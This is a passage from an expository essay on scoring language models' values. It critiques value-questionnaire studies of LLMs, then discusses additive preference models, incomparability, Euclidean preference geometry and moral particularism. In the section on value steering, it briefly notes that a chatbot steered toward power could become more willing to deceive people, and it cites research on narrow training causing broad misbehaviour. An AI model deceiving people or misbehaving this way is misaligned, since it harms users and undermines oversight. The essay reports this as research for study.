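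Yao and colleagues scored five chatbots' answers to 500 provocative questions using an ordinary reward model, a safety rating by ChatGPT and their own value scores. All three methods put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the top and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, at the bottom. The value scores also suggested why Vicuna ranked last, since it did worse on security, conformity, benevolence and universalism. But chatbots that differ this much are easy to rank, so the agreement doesn't show whether the ten value scores could distinguish between two good answers.

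Reward models have also developed in directions other than named attributes. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a successor dataset from 2025, Nvidia asked people which of two answers they preferred overall. Other researchers have instead kept the scores separate for longer. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes methods, including one from 2025, that give a model a vector of rewards and train a set of versions of it. No version can improve on one value without losing on another, and the developer chooses between them by setting weights at the end.

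### Do models fall outside the human range?

The same paper's main result concerns 106 language models and about 95,000 people who took part in the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. The team asked every model 242 questions from the survey in each of 625 scenarios, for a total of 151,250 queries per model. The scenarios varied economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, with five levels of each.

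To place people and models in the same space, the team gave each question a weight of +1, −1 or 0 for each of Schwartz's ten values. They turned the answers into numbers and used the weights to combine them into ten scores, one for each value. On this scale, the average distance between people was 0.527. The models the team classed as closed-source were on average 0.984 from the human mean, and the open-source ones 0.752. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the farthest, at 1.505. Two small Hunyuan models, made by the Chinese company Tencent, were within 0.527 of the human mean. Most models were farther from every country than the two most different countries were from each other.

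Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have settled on a narrow set of values outside the range of human diversity. They suggest that training rewards the answers that society approves of most. When they clustered the survey respondents, most of the closed-source models were closest to the "Dynamic Challengers", a group that contains 10.5% of people and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction.

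It is unclear how much of this comes from the hand-made weights. Five language models decided by majority vote which values each question measures. The paper's example is a question about how important friends are in the respondent's life, which all five models assigned to stimulation and conformity. This is strange, because benevolence is the obvious candidate, and stimulation and conformity are on conflicting sides of Schwartz's circle. The unanimous vote is weak evidence that the assignment is right, because four of the five voters are also among the models whose values the study compares, and models with similar training can make the same mistake.

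If the weights are the same for everyone, they can't create a gap between a model and people who give identical answers. But they determine how large a gap looks and which value it is attributed to. Suppose people's answers to one question average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a model answers 0.6. On a second question, people average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the model answers 0.7. A score based only on the first question puts the model a third of a standard deviation from the average person, while a score based only on the second puts it four standard deviations away. If the second question counts towards stimulation, the model's stimulation score will look abnormal, regardless of what the question was about.

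The paper may also have scored models and people differently. Its formula for models adds up answers with plus and minus signs, while its formula for people averages answers without signs. If someone fully agrees with one statement that counts for stimulation and one that counts against it, the first formula gives 0 and the second gives 1. If the team used the formulas as printed, part of the gap is an artefact. But the reported distances look too small for an unscaled sum over 242 questions, so the actual calculation probably differs from at least one of the formulas.

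Neither formula corrects for people who give high marks to everything. The clusters suggest that this matters, because one group, with 24.4% of respondents, scores low on all ten values, which looks more like a way of answering questionnaires than a set of priorities. A chatbot that agrees that most things are important would look extreme for the same reason.

The comparison with countries is also stricter than it sounds. The largest distance between two countries is 0.484, less than the average distance between people, so many people would also count as "outside" every country. The centre of the Dynamic Challenger group is 0.691 from the human mean, and six of the 22 models in the paper's main table are no farther away than that. Distance alone therefore doesn't make these six models inhuman, though they may differ from people in other directions.

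The result therefore supports the weaker claim that many models answer these questions similarly to one another and differently from the average respondent. Whether they score unusually high on stimulation depends on the weights. Repeating the analysis with weights chosen by people, or on the unweighted answers, would test how much of the pattern remains.

### What a questionnaire score means for a model

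If models' answers don't follow the pattern of Schwartz's circle, a security score of 0.7 may mean something different for a model than for a person. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen et al., 2025) found that ordinary prompts did not produce human-like correlations between values. The match improved a lot when the prompt told the model which value to treat as most important. So models can reproduce the human pattern when given a character to play, but they don't do so by default.

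The 106-model study can't settle the matter, because a question that counts towards both stimulation and conformity makes the two scores rise and fall together, however models treat those values. Its results do contain a hint of the circle, since neighbouring values tended to react alike. The scenarios changed the scores for power, stimulation and hedonism most, and hardly changed those for universalism and benevolence. But these changes show how easily each score moves under pressure, not which values conflict.

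In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) examined whether the scores predict what a model does by changing the scores and looking for changes elsewhere. They wrote 594 statements that express Schwartz's ten values and asked three open models to rate each statement from 1 to 6. They then targeted one value at a time, training a copy of the model to give that value's statements the lowest rating and keep its usual ratings for the other nine.

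They tested the copies on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has only just got out of debt and refuses to lend a friend a large sum. Someone who cares about security would side with the writer, so a copy trained to give security less weight should be more likely to side with the friend. GPT-4o labelled the relevant value and the expected verdict for each post. Two people checked 290 of these labels and found most of them reasonable.

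The results varied widely by model and value. Lowering security produced a gain of 60.7% in Qwen3 8B, but only 12.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and 10.6% in Falcon3 7B, on a weighted measure of how far the verdicts moved in the expected direction. Lowering power had a clear effect only in Llama. Lowering conformity moved the verdicts slightly the wrong way in all three models, although the survey ratings had changed as intended. Nie and colleagues found that statements about actions carried over better than statements about restraint or deference, which may explain the conformity result, since conformity is largely about restraint.

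So a questionnaire score can have some connection with behaviour, but an auditor can't assume it does for a particular model and value. The experiment shows that teaching a model new ratings can change its judgments, but not whether a model's ratings would predict its judgments without that training.

Instead of using a questionnaire, researchers can infer a model's values from its ordinary answers. Yao and colleagues did this because models' questionnaire answers change with the wording of the prompt. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also measures the values a model expresses when it answers users' queries. It uses Huang and colleagues' (2025) definition of values as "normative considerations that influence an AI response to a subjective inquiry". This definition doesn't mention Schwartz, and it allows the categories to come from the answers themselves.

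Huang and colleagues at Anthropic extracted 3,307 values from conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and grouped them under five headings: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. Many of the common ones, such as clarity, thoroughness and transparency, describe good assistance and don't clearly fit any of Schwartz's ten values. That makes sense, since a chatbot mostly answers questions and has no body to protect or career to advance. Other researchers have built value categories from models' own language and found that these predict a model's safety better than Schwartz's do. This is a reason not to use his list for models by default, but with a separate list, researchers can no longer compare models directly with people, which was the appeal of his.

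### Turning one value without moving the others

Separate settings for each value are useful only if changing one leaves the others roughly unchanged. Schwartz's circle of values gives a reason to doubt that it will. A person who stopped caring about security, for example, would probably become more open to stimulation. Nie and colleagues train their system to keep the other nine ratings unchanged, which suppresses the shifts that the circle predicts. The resulting profile may be one that few people have.

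Zhang and colleagues had some success with prompts alone. A prompt designed to raise Qwen2.5-7B's power score increased it from 0.44 to 0.85, while the other nine scores changed little. The team also used the ten scores to predict the least intensive way to change each value in two models, from a prompt up to retraining. On a separate dataset, 14 of the 20 predictions were right. However, a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so always predicting a prompt would have been more accurate than using the scores.

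Stable scores on the other nine values are also weak evidence that nothing else has changed. Honesty is not scored separately, so a chatbot told to value power could become more willing to deceive relatives without any change in its scores. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite research on similar spillover by Betley and colleagues, who found that training a model on one narrow task can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. A check for side effects therefore has to include behaviour that the value scores don't cover.

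Some side effects appear only across a whole population. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated real users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare, an app for recording places people visit. Their benchmark contains 1.1 million actions by 15,571 people. When they prompted models to reason about a user's psychology before acting, the simulated users' values bunched near the extremes. These values varied 35% less than the real users' values after two rounds of reasoning, and 41% less after four.

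To fix this, the team stopped using the prompted model to judge values. Instead, a model trained on real behaviour proposes several actions, and a separate model, also trained on human data, picks the one that best fits the user's ten-value profile in that situation. This brought the variation within about 1% of the real figure. The method also predicted individual behaviour better than the alternatives, but got only 47% of users' review ratings and 32% of their locations right.

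## Can a few scores reproduce what people prefer?

Suppose the hospital's ethics committee has chosen the right values, and its encoder scores every answer on them accurately. The committee still has to turn the scores into a ranking. It uses a weighted sum, so an extra point of compassion always raises an answer's total by the same amount. But how much people care about extra compassion often depends on what else is true of the answer.

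### When values can be added up

The weighted sum is the simplest kind of additive model. In the general form, each value has its own scoring curve, and an option's total is

*v*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) = *v*₁(*a*₁) + … + *v*ₙ(*a*ₙ)

where *a*₁ is the option's level on the first value and *v*₁ converts that level into points. The curves make the model more flexible than fixed weights. For example, the first bit of comfort can earn more points than the next bit. But the points for comfort can never depend on the level of honesty.

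Whether such a model can exist depends on preferential independence. A group of values is preferentially independent of the others if people's ranking of the group's possible combinations of levels stays the same, whatever levels the other values are fixed at. If this holds for every group, the values are mutually preferentially independent.

Every additive model satisfies mutual preferential independence. If two options have the same level of a value, that value adds the same number of points to both totals, so the shared level doesn't affect which option ranks higher. Gérard Debreu proved around 1960 that the reverse is also true under certain technical conditions. If preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and at least three of the values make a difference, then mutual preferential independence guarantees that an additive model exists. With only two values, an extra condition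 is needed. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, made such independence conditions a standard part of decision analysis.

An additive model can fail to reproduce preferences even when more of each value is always better. Suppose the committee always prefers more honesty, more comfort, and more time for the dying father. If he has weeks to live, it prefers a frank and painful answer to a vague and comforting one, because the family can still act on the information. If he has an hour, it prefers the comforting answer. To match both preferences, the model would have to give the frank answer's extra honesty more points than the other answer's extra comfort in the first case, and fewer in the second. It can't, because he has the same amount of time whichever answer is given, so the points for time cancel out in each comparison.

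In *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence*, Engel and Wellman (2014) consider it natural in many settings to assume that a single attribute is independent of the rest. But they describe mutual independence as a "sweeping condition" that rarely holds in practice. In their examples, a buyer of hard drives may care more about fast access if the drive is large, and may accept a less reliable drive if it has a strong warranty.

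An additive model can also rank outcomes correctly when they are certain and still misjudge risks. *Graphical Models for Preference and Utility* (2013) gives the example of a person who values being healthy and wealthy at 5, healthy and poor at 2, sick and wealthy at 1, and sick and poor at 0. A rule that gives two points for health and one for wealth ranks these four outcomes correctly. But the person prefers a coin toss between the best and worst outcomes, worth 2.5 on average, to one between the two middle outcomes, worth 1.5. An additive rule has to score the tosses equally, because both give an even chance of health and of wealth. The nurse faces a similar gamble, since she can't be sure how the daughter will react.

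### Surgery and consent

Adding weighted scores fails more plainly when one factor reverses the effect of another. Suppose that not operating on a patient is worth 0, whether or not the patient has signed a consent form. Operating without consent is worth −10, and operating with consent is worth +5. If surgery and consent each get one weight, the weight for consent must be 0, because the two cases without surgery are worth the same. But then the two cases with surgery also get the same total, although operating without consent is 15 points worse.

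If surgery is better than no surgery for patients who agree to it and worse for patients who don't, no fixed weight for surgery can fit both groups, because it would have to be both positive and negative.

Examples like this one are also a problem for contrast arguments, which are common in moral philosophy. A philosopher compares two cases that differ in a single factor and draws a general conclusion about that factor. James Rachels published a famous example in 1975. One man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same, but the child slips in the bath and drowns while the man watches without helping. The two men seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself.

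Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that arguments of this type assume that moral factors add up. If every factor contributed a fixed amount, a factor that made no difference in one pair of cases would make no difference anywhere. But consent makes no difference between the two cases without surgery and an enormous difference between the two with surgery, so someone who compared only the first pair would wrongly conclude that consent is irrelevant. Kagan's point shows that one pair of cases isn't enough to prove Rachels right about killing and letting die, though it doesn't show that he was wrong.

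In 1903, the philosopher G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes for which the two differ "organic unities". *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a football team of mediocre players who coordinate well and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

Jonathan Dancy goes further with his holism about reasons, the view that the same fact can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. For example, the fact that you borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to the friend. Dancy argues that if you discover the friend stole it from a library, you no longer have any reason to return it to the friend, because the borrowing has stopped counting as a reason rather than being outweighed by the theft. The Stanford Encyclopedia of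 Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* cites Dancy in connection with powerful arguments against the claim that principles must lie behind every moral truth.

### Putting the interactions back

Defenders of additive models can reply that these examples only show that someone chose the wrong dimensions. If the committee replaces "surgery" and "consent" with "surgery the patient agreed to" and "surgery the patient didn't agree to", weights of 5 and −10 give the right totals. It can also keep the old dimensions and add an interaction term, which multiplies them together:

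value = −10 × surgery + 15 × surgery × consent

where each factor is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The same move works for the book. The reason to return it was never just that you borrowed it from your friend, but that you borrowed it from its rightful owner. A holist can answer that this new reason has exceptions as well. The rightful owner might, for instance, want the book back only to destroy the last surviving copy. Every exception adds another condition to the description.

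The reply is mathematically correct, because any complete ranking of a finite list of cases can be written as a sum if every case gets its own dimension. But the sum may then need many terms. Ten yes-or-no factors have 45 possible pairs, 120 triples, and 1,023 combinations in all. So holism doesn't rule out an additive model, but it gives a reason to doubt that a few hand-defined terms will be enough.

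Engel and Wellman use a compromise between a purely additive model and a full table of combinations, called generalised additive independence, which adds up scores for small, possibly overlapping groups of attributes. Suppose there are ten attributes with five levels each. A purely additive model needs 50 numbers, and a table with an entry for every combination needs almost 9.8 million. If each attribute interacts only with its neighbours in a chain, nine overlapping pairs are enough, and they need 225 numbers. Engel and Wellman simulated auctions with randomly generated preferences of this general form. Under most circumstances, auctions that allowed for the interactions produced significantly more total benefit for buyers and sellers than auctions that used an additive approximation. However, they built the interactions into the simulated preferences, so the result doesn't show how common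 interactions are in real preferences.

An encoder can also account for the interaction when it assigns the value scores. A language model that reads about a surgeon operating on an unwilling patient can give the action a very low score for respecting the patient's choice, and a much higher one if the patient agreed. A sum of such scores can then rank the cases correctly. The surgery example is therefore a stronger objection to adding up separate facts than to adding up value scores from an encoder that has read the whole situation.

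This solution works less well in the case of the dying father. To match the committee's preferences with fixed weights, the encoder would have to give the same frank answer a higher honesty score when he has weeks to live than when he has an hour, even though the answer is equally honest in both cases. The score would then measure how much honesty matters in each case, so the encoder would in effect be setting the weights, and the committee could no longer see or change them.

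### When neither option is better

Even with interactions, an additive model gives every option a single total, so for any two options, either one scores higher or they tie. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that for some pairs of valuable options, neither is better and they aren't equally good either.

Raz's argument relies on small improvements. Suppose a nurse thinks that phoning the daughter now is neither better nor worse than waiting to tell her in person. If the two options were equal, any improvement to the phone call, such as finding a quieter room, would make it better than waiting. If the nurse still thinks that neither is better after such an improvement, the original options weren't equal. Raz calls such options incomparable.

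Ruth Chang agrees that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but argues that they are still comparable, through a fourth relation she calls being "on a par". In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and that would still be so if Mozart were slightly more creative. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an invented and very bad painter. A series of painters, each slightly better than the last, could lead from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang argues that if one painter in the series is comparable with Mozart, the next must be too, because the difference between them is so small. Michelangelo must therefore be comparable with Mozart.

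The argument depends on that claim about small differences, and similar reasoning is unreliable elsewhere. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but removing enough grains does. The philosopher John Broome explains the same judgments by vagueness. On his account, it can be indeterminate which of two options is better, just as it can be indeterminate whether someone is bald.

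If Raz or Chang is right, one number per option cannot represent the nurse's judgments. The plain phone call and the visit must get equal numbers, because neither is better. The improved call must get a higher number than the plain one, so it also gets a higher number than the visit, although the nurse judges that it is not better than the visit. If Broome is right, using a single number per option gives a definite answer to a question that has none.

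Scores on several criteria can represent preferences that a single score cannot. Suppose one option counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The committee scores the plain call 3 for speed and 1 for warmth, the improved call 3 and 2, and the visit 1 and 4. The improved call then ranks above the plain one, and neither call ranks above or below the visit. This reproduces the nurse's judgments, though it can't distinguish incomparability from parity. It also doesn't settle whether to call or visit, so a chatbot that has to choose would need a further rule.

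### How many criteria an incomplete ranking needs

Mathematicians measure the number of criteria that an incomplete ranking needs by its order dimension. This is the smallest number of complete rankings that together reproduce it, meaning that option A is above option B in the incomplete ranking exactly when A is above B in all the complete ones. A complete ranking has order dimension 1, however many options it contains.

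Some short lists of options need many criteria. Suppose a committee has ten values and refuses to trade any of them for another. It has twenty possible answers, of which ten are "narrow" and serve just one value each, and ten are "broad" and serve every value except one. A broad answer is better than nine of the narrow ones, because it serves their values and others as well. But it is neither better nor worse than the narrow answer that serves the one value it leaves out. For example, the committee can't rank the answer that serves everything but honesty against the answer that serves only honesty.

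To reproduce this, at least one complete ranking must put "only honesty" above "everything but honesty". Otherwise "everything but honesty" would be higher in every ranking and would wrongly count as better. The same is true for compassion and each of the other values.

No single ranking can put "only X" above "everything but X" for two different values. Suppose one did so for honesty and compassion. "Only honesty" would be above "everything but honesty", which has to be above "only compassion". That would be above "everything but compassion", which has to be above "only honesty", so "only honesty" would rank above itself. Each of the ten values therefore needs its own ranking, and the ten cannot be merged into nine criteria.

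The committee needs all ten criteria because it refuses every trade-off. If it ranked all twenty answers from best to worst, one criterion would be enough. Real committees are probably somewhere in between, and finding the exact number of criteria they need can be hard. Computers can quickly check whether two criteria are enough, but for three or more, no known method is fast in every case.

### People as points among their options

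In the committee's examples, more of a value has always been better. The daughter may instead want some frankness but not as much as possible. Ideal-point models can represent this kind of preference, because each person has a favourite position in the space and prefers whichever option is nearest to it. One example is the method Yao and colleagues proposed for steering chatbots, which rewards answers close to a target vector. *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2022) lists others in political science, recommender systems and the software behind Twitter's Community Notes.

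The options can also be the values themselves. Suppose Schwartz's ten values are points on a flat map, and each person ranks them from nearest to farthest from their own position. For any two values, the line halfway between them separates the people who prefer one from the people who prefer the other. Ten values have 45 such lines, which divide the map into regions. Everyone in the same region has the same ranking, so the number of regions is the number of different rankings the map allows.

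Smith (2014) shows how to count the regions by adding one value at a time. Nine values divide the map into at most 583 regions. A tenth value adds nine new lines, one for each of the old values, and each new line cuts 37 of the old regions in two. Ten values therefore give at most 583 + 9 × 37 = 916 regions.

I. J. Good and Nicolaus Tideman published a general formula in 1977. With *n* options in *d* dimensions, the largest possible number of rankings is

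|*s*(*n*, *n*)| + |*s*(*n*, *n* − 1)| + … + |*s*(*n*, *n* − *d*)|

Each term |*s*(*n*, *k*)| is a Stirling number of the first kind. It counts the ways to rearrange *n* items so that they form exactly *k* loops. The items in a loop take one another's places, and an item that stays put is a loop by itself. For ten items, one rearrangement has ten loops, 45 have nine (the swaps of two items) and 870 have eight. These are the three terms for two dimensions, and they again add up to 916. *Practical approach to 2-Euclidean Preferences* (Dvořák, Pokorný and colleagues, 2025) credits the same result to earlier work by Joseph Bennett and William Hays.

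The figures below, from Smith, show the most rankings of ten options that people can have if they share the same map and differ only in their ideal points, or share the same scores and differ only in their weights. Ten options have 3,628,800 possible strict rankings, so a two-dimensional map allows about one in 4,000 of them. A weighted sum of two scores allows even fewer.

| Dimensions | Nearest to an ideal point | Weighted sum |
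|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 2 |
| 2 | 916 | 90 |
| 3 | 10,366 | 1,742 |
| 5 | 342,964 | 128,288 |
| 7 | 2,239,344 | 1,575,648 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 |

For example, if the committee scores ten answers on its three values, it can produce at most 1,742 different rankings by changing the weights, even with negative weights. Changing the scores can make other rankings possible. Likewise, moving the values on the map changes which 916 rankings are available. Any single person's ranking fits on a line, so the limit applies only to a group of people who share one map.

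### Groups that no small map can hold

Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004), in *Euclidean preferences*, asked how many dimensions are enough to represent any group's preferences. For *I* people and *A* options, the answer is the smaller of *I* and *A* − 1. If nobody is indifferent between any options, one dimension fewer may be enough in some cases where there are fewer people than options. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, describe closing this gap as an open problem. The gap doesn't affect a large group that ranks ten values, which may need nine dimensions but never more.

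In the groups that need so many dimensions, people rank the values in the same repeating order but start at different points. Suppose one nurse ranks honesty first, compassion second and respect for the family's choice third. A second nurse ranks compassion first, then respect, then honesty, and a third ranks respect first, then honesty, then compassion. When three values lie on a line, nobody can be farthest from the middle one, so nobody ranks it last. But each value is last for one of these nurses, so their rankings don't fit on a line. The same pattern with ten people and ten values doesn't fit into eight dimensions.

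A flat map can fail to represent the preferences of just three people over eight options. If we draw a circle around each person through the same option, each circle contains everything that person prefers to that option. Suppose that, of the other seven options, three are each preferred to it by a different person alone, three by a different pair, and one by all three people. The map then needs eight regions, seven inside the circles for these options and one outside them all. But three circles that pass through the same point divide the map into at most seven regions.

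### How much of the possible range people use

These results concern the preferences people could have, and real preferences are much less varied. In Schwartz's data, benevolence usually ranks near the top and power at the bottom, so rankings that put power first and benevolence last are probably rare. If people's actual rankings are all among the 916 that some map allows, that map can reproduce them all. The nine-dimensional bound likewise concerns the worst possible group, and it isn't evidence that any hospital or country is like that.

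Thorburn and colleagues calculated that if every ranking is equally likely, a map with few dimensions compared with the numbers of people and options can almost never fit a group's rankings exactly. For groups whose rankings are too varied to fit, they also estimated the best available map's error for a new person. In some cases, the map puts at least 7% of pairs in the wrong order on average, which would be about three of the 45 pairs for ten options. They acknowledge that real preferences are not evenly spread and that it isn't clear how this would change their bounds.

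Dvořák and colleagues report that at least 91.5% of the elections in PrefLib, a public library of real preference data, do not fit two dimensions exactly. This is some evidence against representing preferences in so few dimensions, but an exact fit is a very strict test. A single voter who carelessly swaps two neighbouring candidates can make an election fail it, so the 91.5% figure doesn't measure how large the typical error is.

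*Euclidean revealed preferences* (2013) used a statistical test instead and strongly rejected the ideal-point model in three US national elections. The study also added an unobserved dimension for valence, which usually means qualities such as competence that all voters like in a candidate, and calculated how much voters would have to differ for this version to fit the data. Choosing a candidate is different from ranking one's values, but the result is a reason not to assume that distance on a map explains choices. To measure how well a few dimensions can approximate preferences, researchers fit low-rank models, which describe many people's preferences with a few learned dimensions, and measure the remaining errors.

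## Can any fixed list of value categories be complete?

Nine dimensions are enough to reproduce any group's rankings of ten values, but that helps little if the ten leave out an important value. Schwartz's list omits health and has no separate category for honesty. Adding two categories would fix those gaps, but some philosophers think no number of additions would be enough, because a decent person's moral knowledge doesn't consist of rules and categories that anyone could write down.

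### Why a rule book for kindness runs out

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues that no adult moral outlook can be codified, meaning that no set of rules, applied mechanically, would give the right answer in every case. He takes from Aristotle the view that generalisations about how to behave "hold only for the most part". In his view, however carefully people draft the rules, they will meet cases in which following them seems wrong.

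Suppose a hospital forbids its nurses to say anything false about a patient's condition. A daughter driving on a motorway at night phones to ask whether her father has died. The hospital might add an exception that lets nurses lie to callers who are driving. But a second driver needs the truth because she will turn back to fetch her mother if her father has died, so the exception needs its own exception.

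McDowell's account of kindness is a more direct problem for value dimensions. A kind person pays attention to other people's feelings, but sometimes sparing one person's feelings would be wrong because someone else has a right. If kindness is a virtue that leads only to right action, a kind person must also notice rights and be able to tell when they matter more. McDowell concludes that the names of the virtues refer to different uses of a single ability to see what a situation requires, "not a batch of independent sensitivities". On this view, the ethics committee can't score the nurse's lie on compassion without first asking whether the daughter had a right to the truth.

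This conclusion depends on a demanding definition of virtue. If "compassion" only means gentleness towards people's feelings, a lie can be very compassionate and still be wrong, and the committee can score compassion and respect separately. Questionnaires and AI datasets mostly use these words in this weaker sense. But then the scores alone don't determine what to do, so the judgment that McDowell builds into each virtue has to be built into the rule that combines the scores.

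He also doubts that good people reach their decisions by weighing reasons. In his example, a courageous person who faces danger for a good cause does not weigh the danger against the cause. The cause silences the danger, which means that the danger is no reason at all to run away in that situation. A weighted sum could reproduce this by giving the danger a weight of zero, but something outside the sum would have to determine when to do so. The same would be true if Dancy's holism about reasons were correct.

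McDowell denies that people who behave consistently must be following a rule, even one they can't state. He uses an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote earlier fits both his rule and ours. So even in arithmetic, people continue in the same way partly because they share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. McDowell thinks that moral teaching also relies on such a shared sense. A child sees a few examples of kindness, hears some talk about them, and can then recognise new ones without having guessed a hidden formula.

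### What cruel acts have in common

McDowell made a related claim about words in a 1981 paper, *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*. Beating a dog is cruel, and so is reading a shy pupil's love letter aloud to the class, or saying nothing to someone who begs for an answer. These acts have little in common when described without evaluative words. One uses force, one uses speech, and the last involves doing nothing. McDowell argues that there may be no way to group exactly the cruel acts in purely descriptive terms, a claim philosophers call the shapelessness thesis. If so, someone who didn't see the point of calling things cruel couldn't apply the word to new cases, however long a list of old ones they had.

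If the thesis is right, a checklist of observable features can't replace an understanding of the category. An annotation guide might tell people to mark a text as opposed to benevolence if it mentions injury, insults or exclusion. This rule would miss a text about someone who harms another person by saying nothing, and it would wrongly include one about a dentist who hurts a patient during treatment.

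In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) defend the opposite view. People learn a word like "cruel" from a limited number of examples, then apply it to new cases and mostly agree with one another. They argue that the best explanation is that the examples share something that the learner picks up. This shared pattern may be enormously complicated, and could even be a disjunction of the form "has this feature, or that one, or that one".

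They also argue from consistency. Moral words apply because of how things are, which is why people expect someone who accepts abortion but opposes infanticide to point to a difference between the two. If the acts we call cruel followed no pattern in their descriptive features, it would be incredible that people apply the word so consistently.

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, offers several ways to explain the skill without a shared pattern. One draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people identify robins as birds faster than they identify penguins, which suggests that they have learned what typical birds are like rather than a feature all birds share. Another concerns filial piety, which people in China may see in an elderly man who dances in bright costumes for his even older parents. A foreigner could notice everything that many such dances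 have in common and still not know why they count as pious.

Tsu also points out that people apply "jade" consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. This example is less convincing because "jadeite or nephrite" is a short, usable rule. Tsu dismisses such disjunctions only because nobody was ever interested in denying them. But a usable disjunction is all that someone building a classifier needs, and nobody has written one for "cruel".

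Part of the dispute disappears once the shapelessness thesis is stated precisely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes a weak version from a strong one. According to the weak version, no descriptive pattern is part of the meaning of "cruel", so someone can understand the word without knowing such a pattern. According to the strong version, cruel acts share no descriptive pattern, so even someone who knows which acts are cruel couldn't find one. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, finds no direct argument for the strong version in the literature, and notes that a pattern too complex for language or thought would still be a pattern. He also argues that many non-evaluative words are probably shapeless too. "Pain" and "belief", for example, may pick out states that have nothing in common when described in non-psychological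 terms.

In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) argues that anyone who thinks the descriptive and evaluative parts of a word like "cruel" can't be separated must also accept the strong version. But the weak version is enough to limit what a list of categories can do. An encoder can use the label "benevolence" to identify what to look for only if it has already learned how people use the word.

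### A pattern that nobody can write down

The philosopher Jay Garfield objected to Jackson, Pettit and Smith that creatures with limited minds can learn a pattern only if it is short and clear, and that nobody has produced such a pattern even for "game". This objection assumes that people can learn only what they could also state. Paul Churchland's *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues* (1998) gives a reason to doubt that assumption, using artificial neural networks as a model of how people acquire moral knowledge.

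A simple network of this kind takes in a situation as a list of numbers. Each unit in a middle layer multiplies those numbers by its own weights, adds them up and passes on the result. An output unit then combines these results into an answer, such as "cruel" or "not cruel". A training procedure compares the answer with the correct one and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many examples, cases that deserve the same answer tend to produce similar activity in the middle layer, where they cluster around a typical case, or prototype. The network classifies a new case by where it falls among these clusters, without storing a rule.

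A network with 1,000 inputs, 80 middle units and one output has 80,080 weights. Together they fully specify how the network sorts situations described by those 1,000 inputs. So if the network applies "cruel" correctly, Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that a pattern exists and can be learned from a limited number of examples. But the network encodes that pattern in 80,080 numbers, and no one could turn them into a definition or a few named dimensions.

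A few examples can teach such a long pattern because the learner contributes most of it. A description of what someone has learned need be no longer than a description of the state they started in, the examples they saw and the procedure that changed them. The examples of cruelty that a child meets may fit on a few pages, but a description of the child's brain would not. McDowell similarly says that sparse teaching works only against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life.

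In a later paper, *Rules: The Basis of Morality…?*, Churchland compares moral knowledge to knowing how to play the piano or chess, skills that are very hard to write down as rules that would turn a reader into a master. He also argues that a brain would be too slow to search through countless rules while a situation unfolds. It works quickly because it does its elementary computations in parallel.

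Churchland's account also explains how people can agree on a list of values and still disagree about a case. In his example of abortion, one side sees the early fetus as a "mindless clutch of cells" and the other as an "innocent and defenseless person". Both sides can agree that killing innocent people is wrong, but they place the fetus near different prototypes. Two encoders that differed in this way could reach opposite verdicts even if a committee gave them identical categories and weights.

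But fast, wordless judgment doesn't prove that there are no rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the reply that people can simply see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules. It also reports Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's argument that nobody could judge new cases reliably unless a finite number of considerations mattered and their exceptions followed regular patterns. Critics answer that even wise people may fail in completely new situations. That answer defends the view that there are no rules, but a hospital chatbot will have to handle such situations every week, and it may fail in them too.

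We also can't tell which values are good from an account of how people learn them. A network trained on the judgments of a cruel community would learn that community's pattern just as well. Ward, in *Defending Ethical Naturalism*, separates Churchland's explanation of how people come to have their ethical beliefs from his explanation of why some values are better than others.

### Five principles on one map

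Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, tried to build a small moral space out of prototypes. In *The Ethics of Technology* (2017), he proposed five principles for judging new technologies: weighing costs against benefits, taking precautions against serious harm, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Each principle has at least one prototype, or paradigm case, to which it clearly applies. Peterson judges every other case by the principle whose paradigm case it most resembles.

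If similarity is distance on a map, a case falls under the principle whose paradigm is nearest. Suppose the paradigm for autonomy is at (0, 0), the paradigm for precaution is at (5, 0), and the case of a chatbot that withholds a prognosis from a patient's family is at (2, 1). The case is √(4 + 1), or about 2.2, from autonomy and √(9 + 1), or about 3.2, from precaution, so it falls under autonomy. The border between two neighbouring principles runs halfway between their paradigms.

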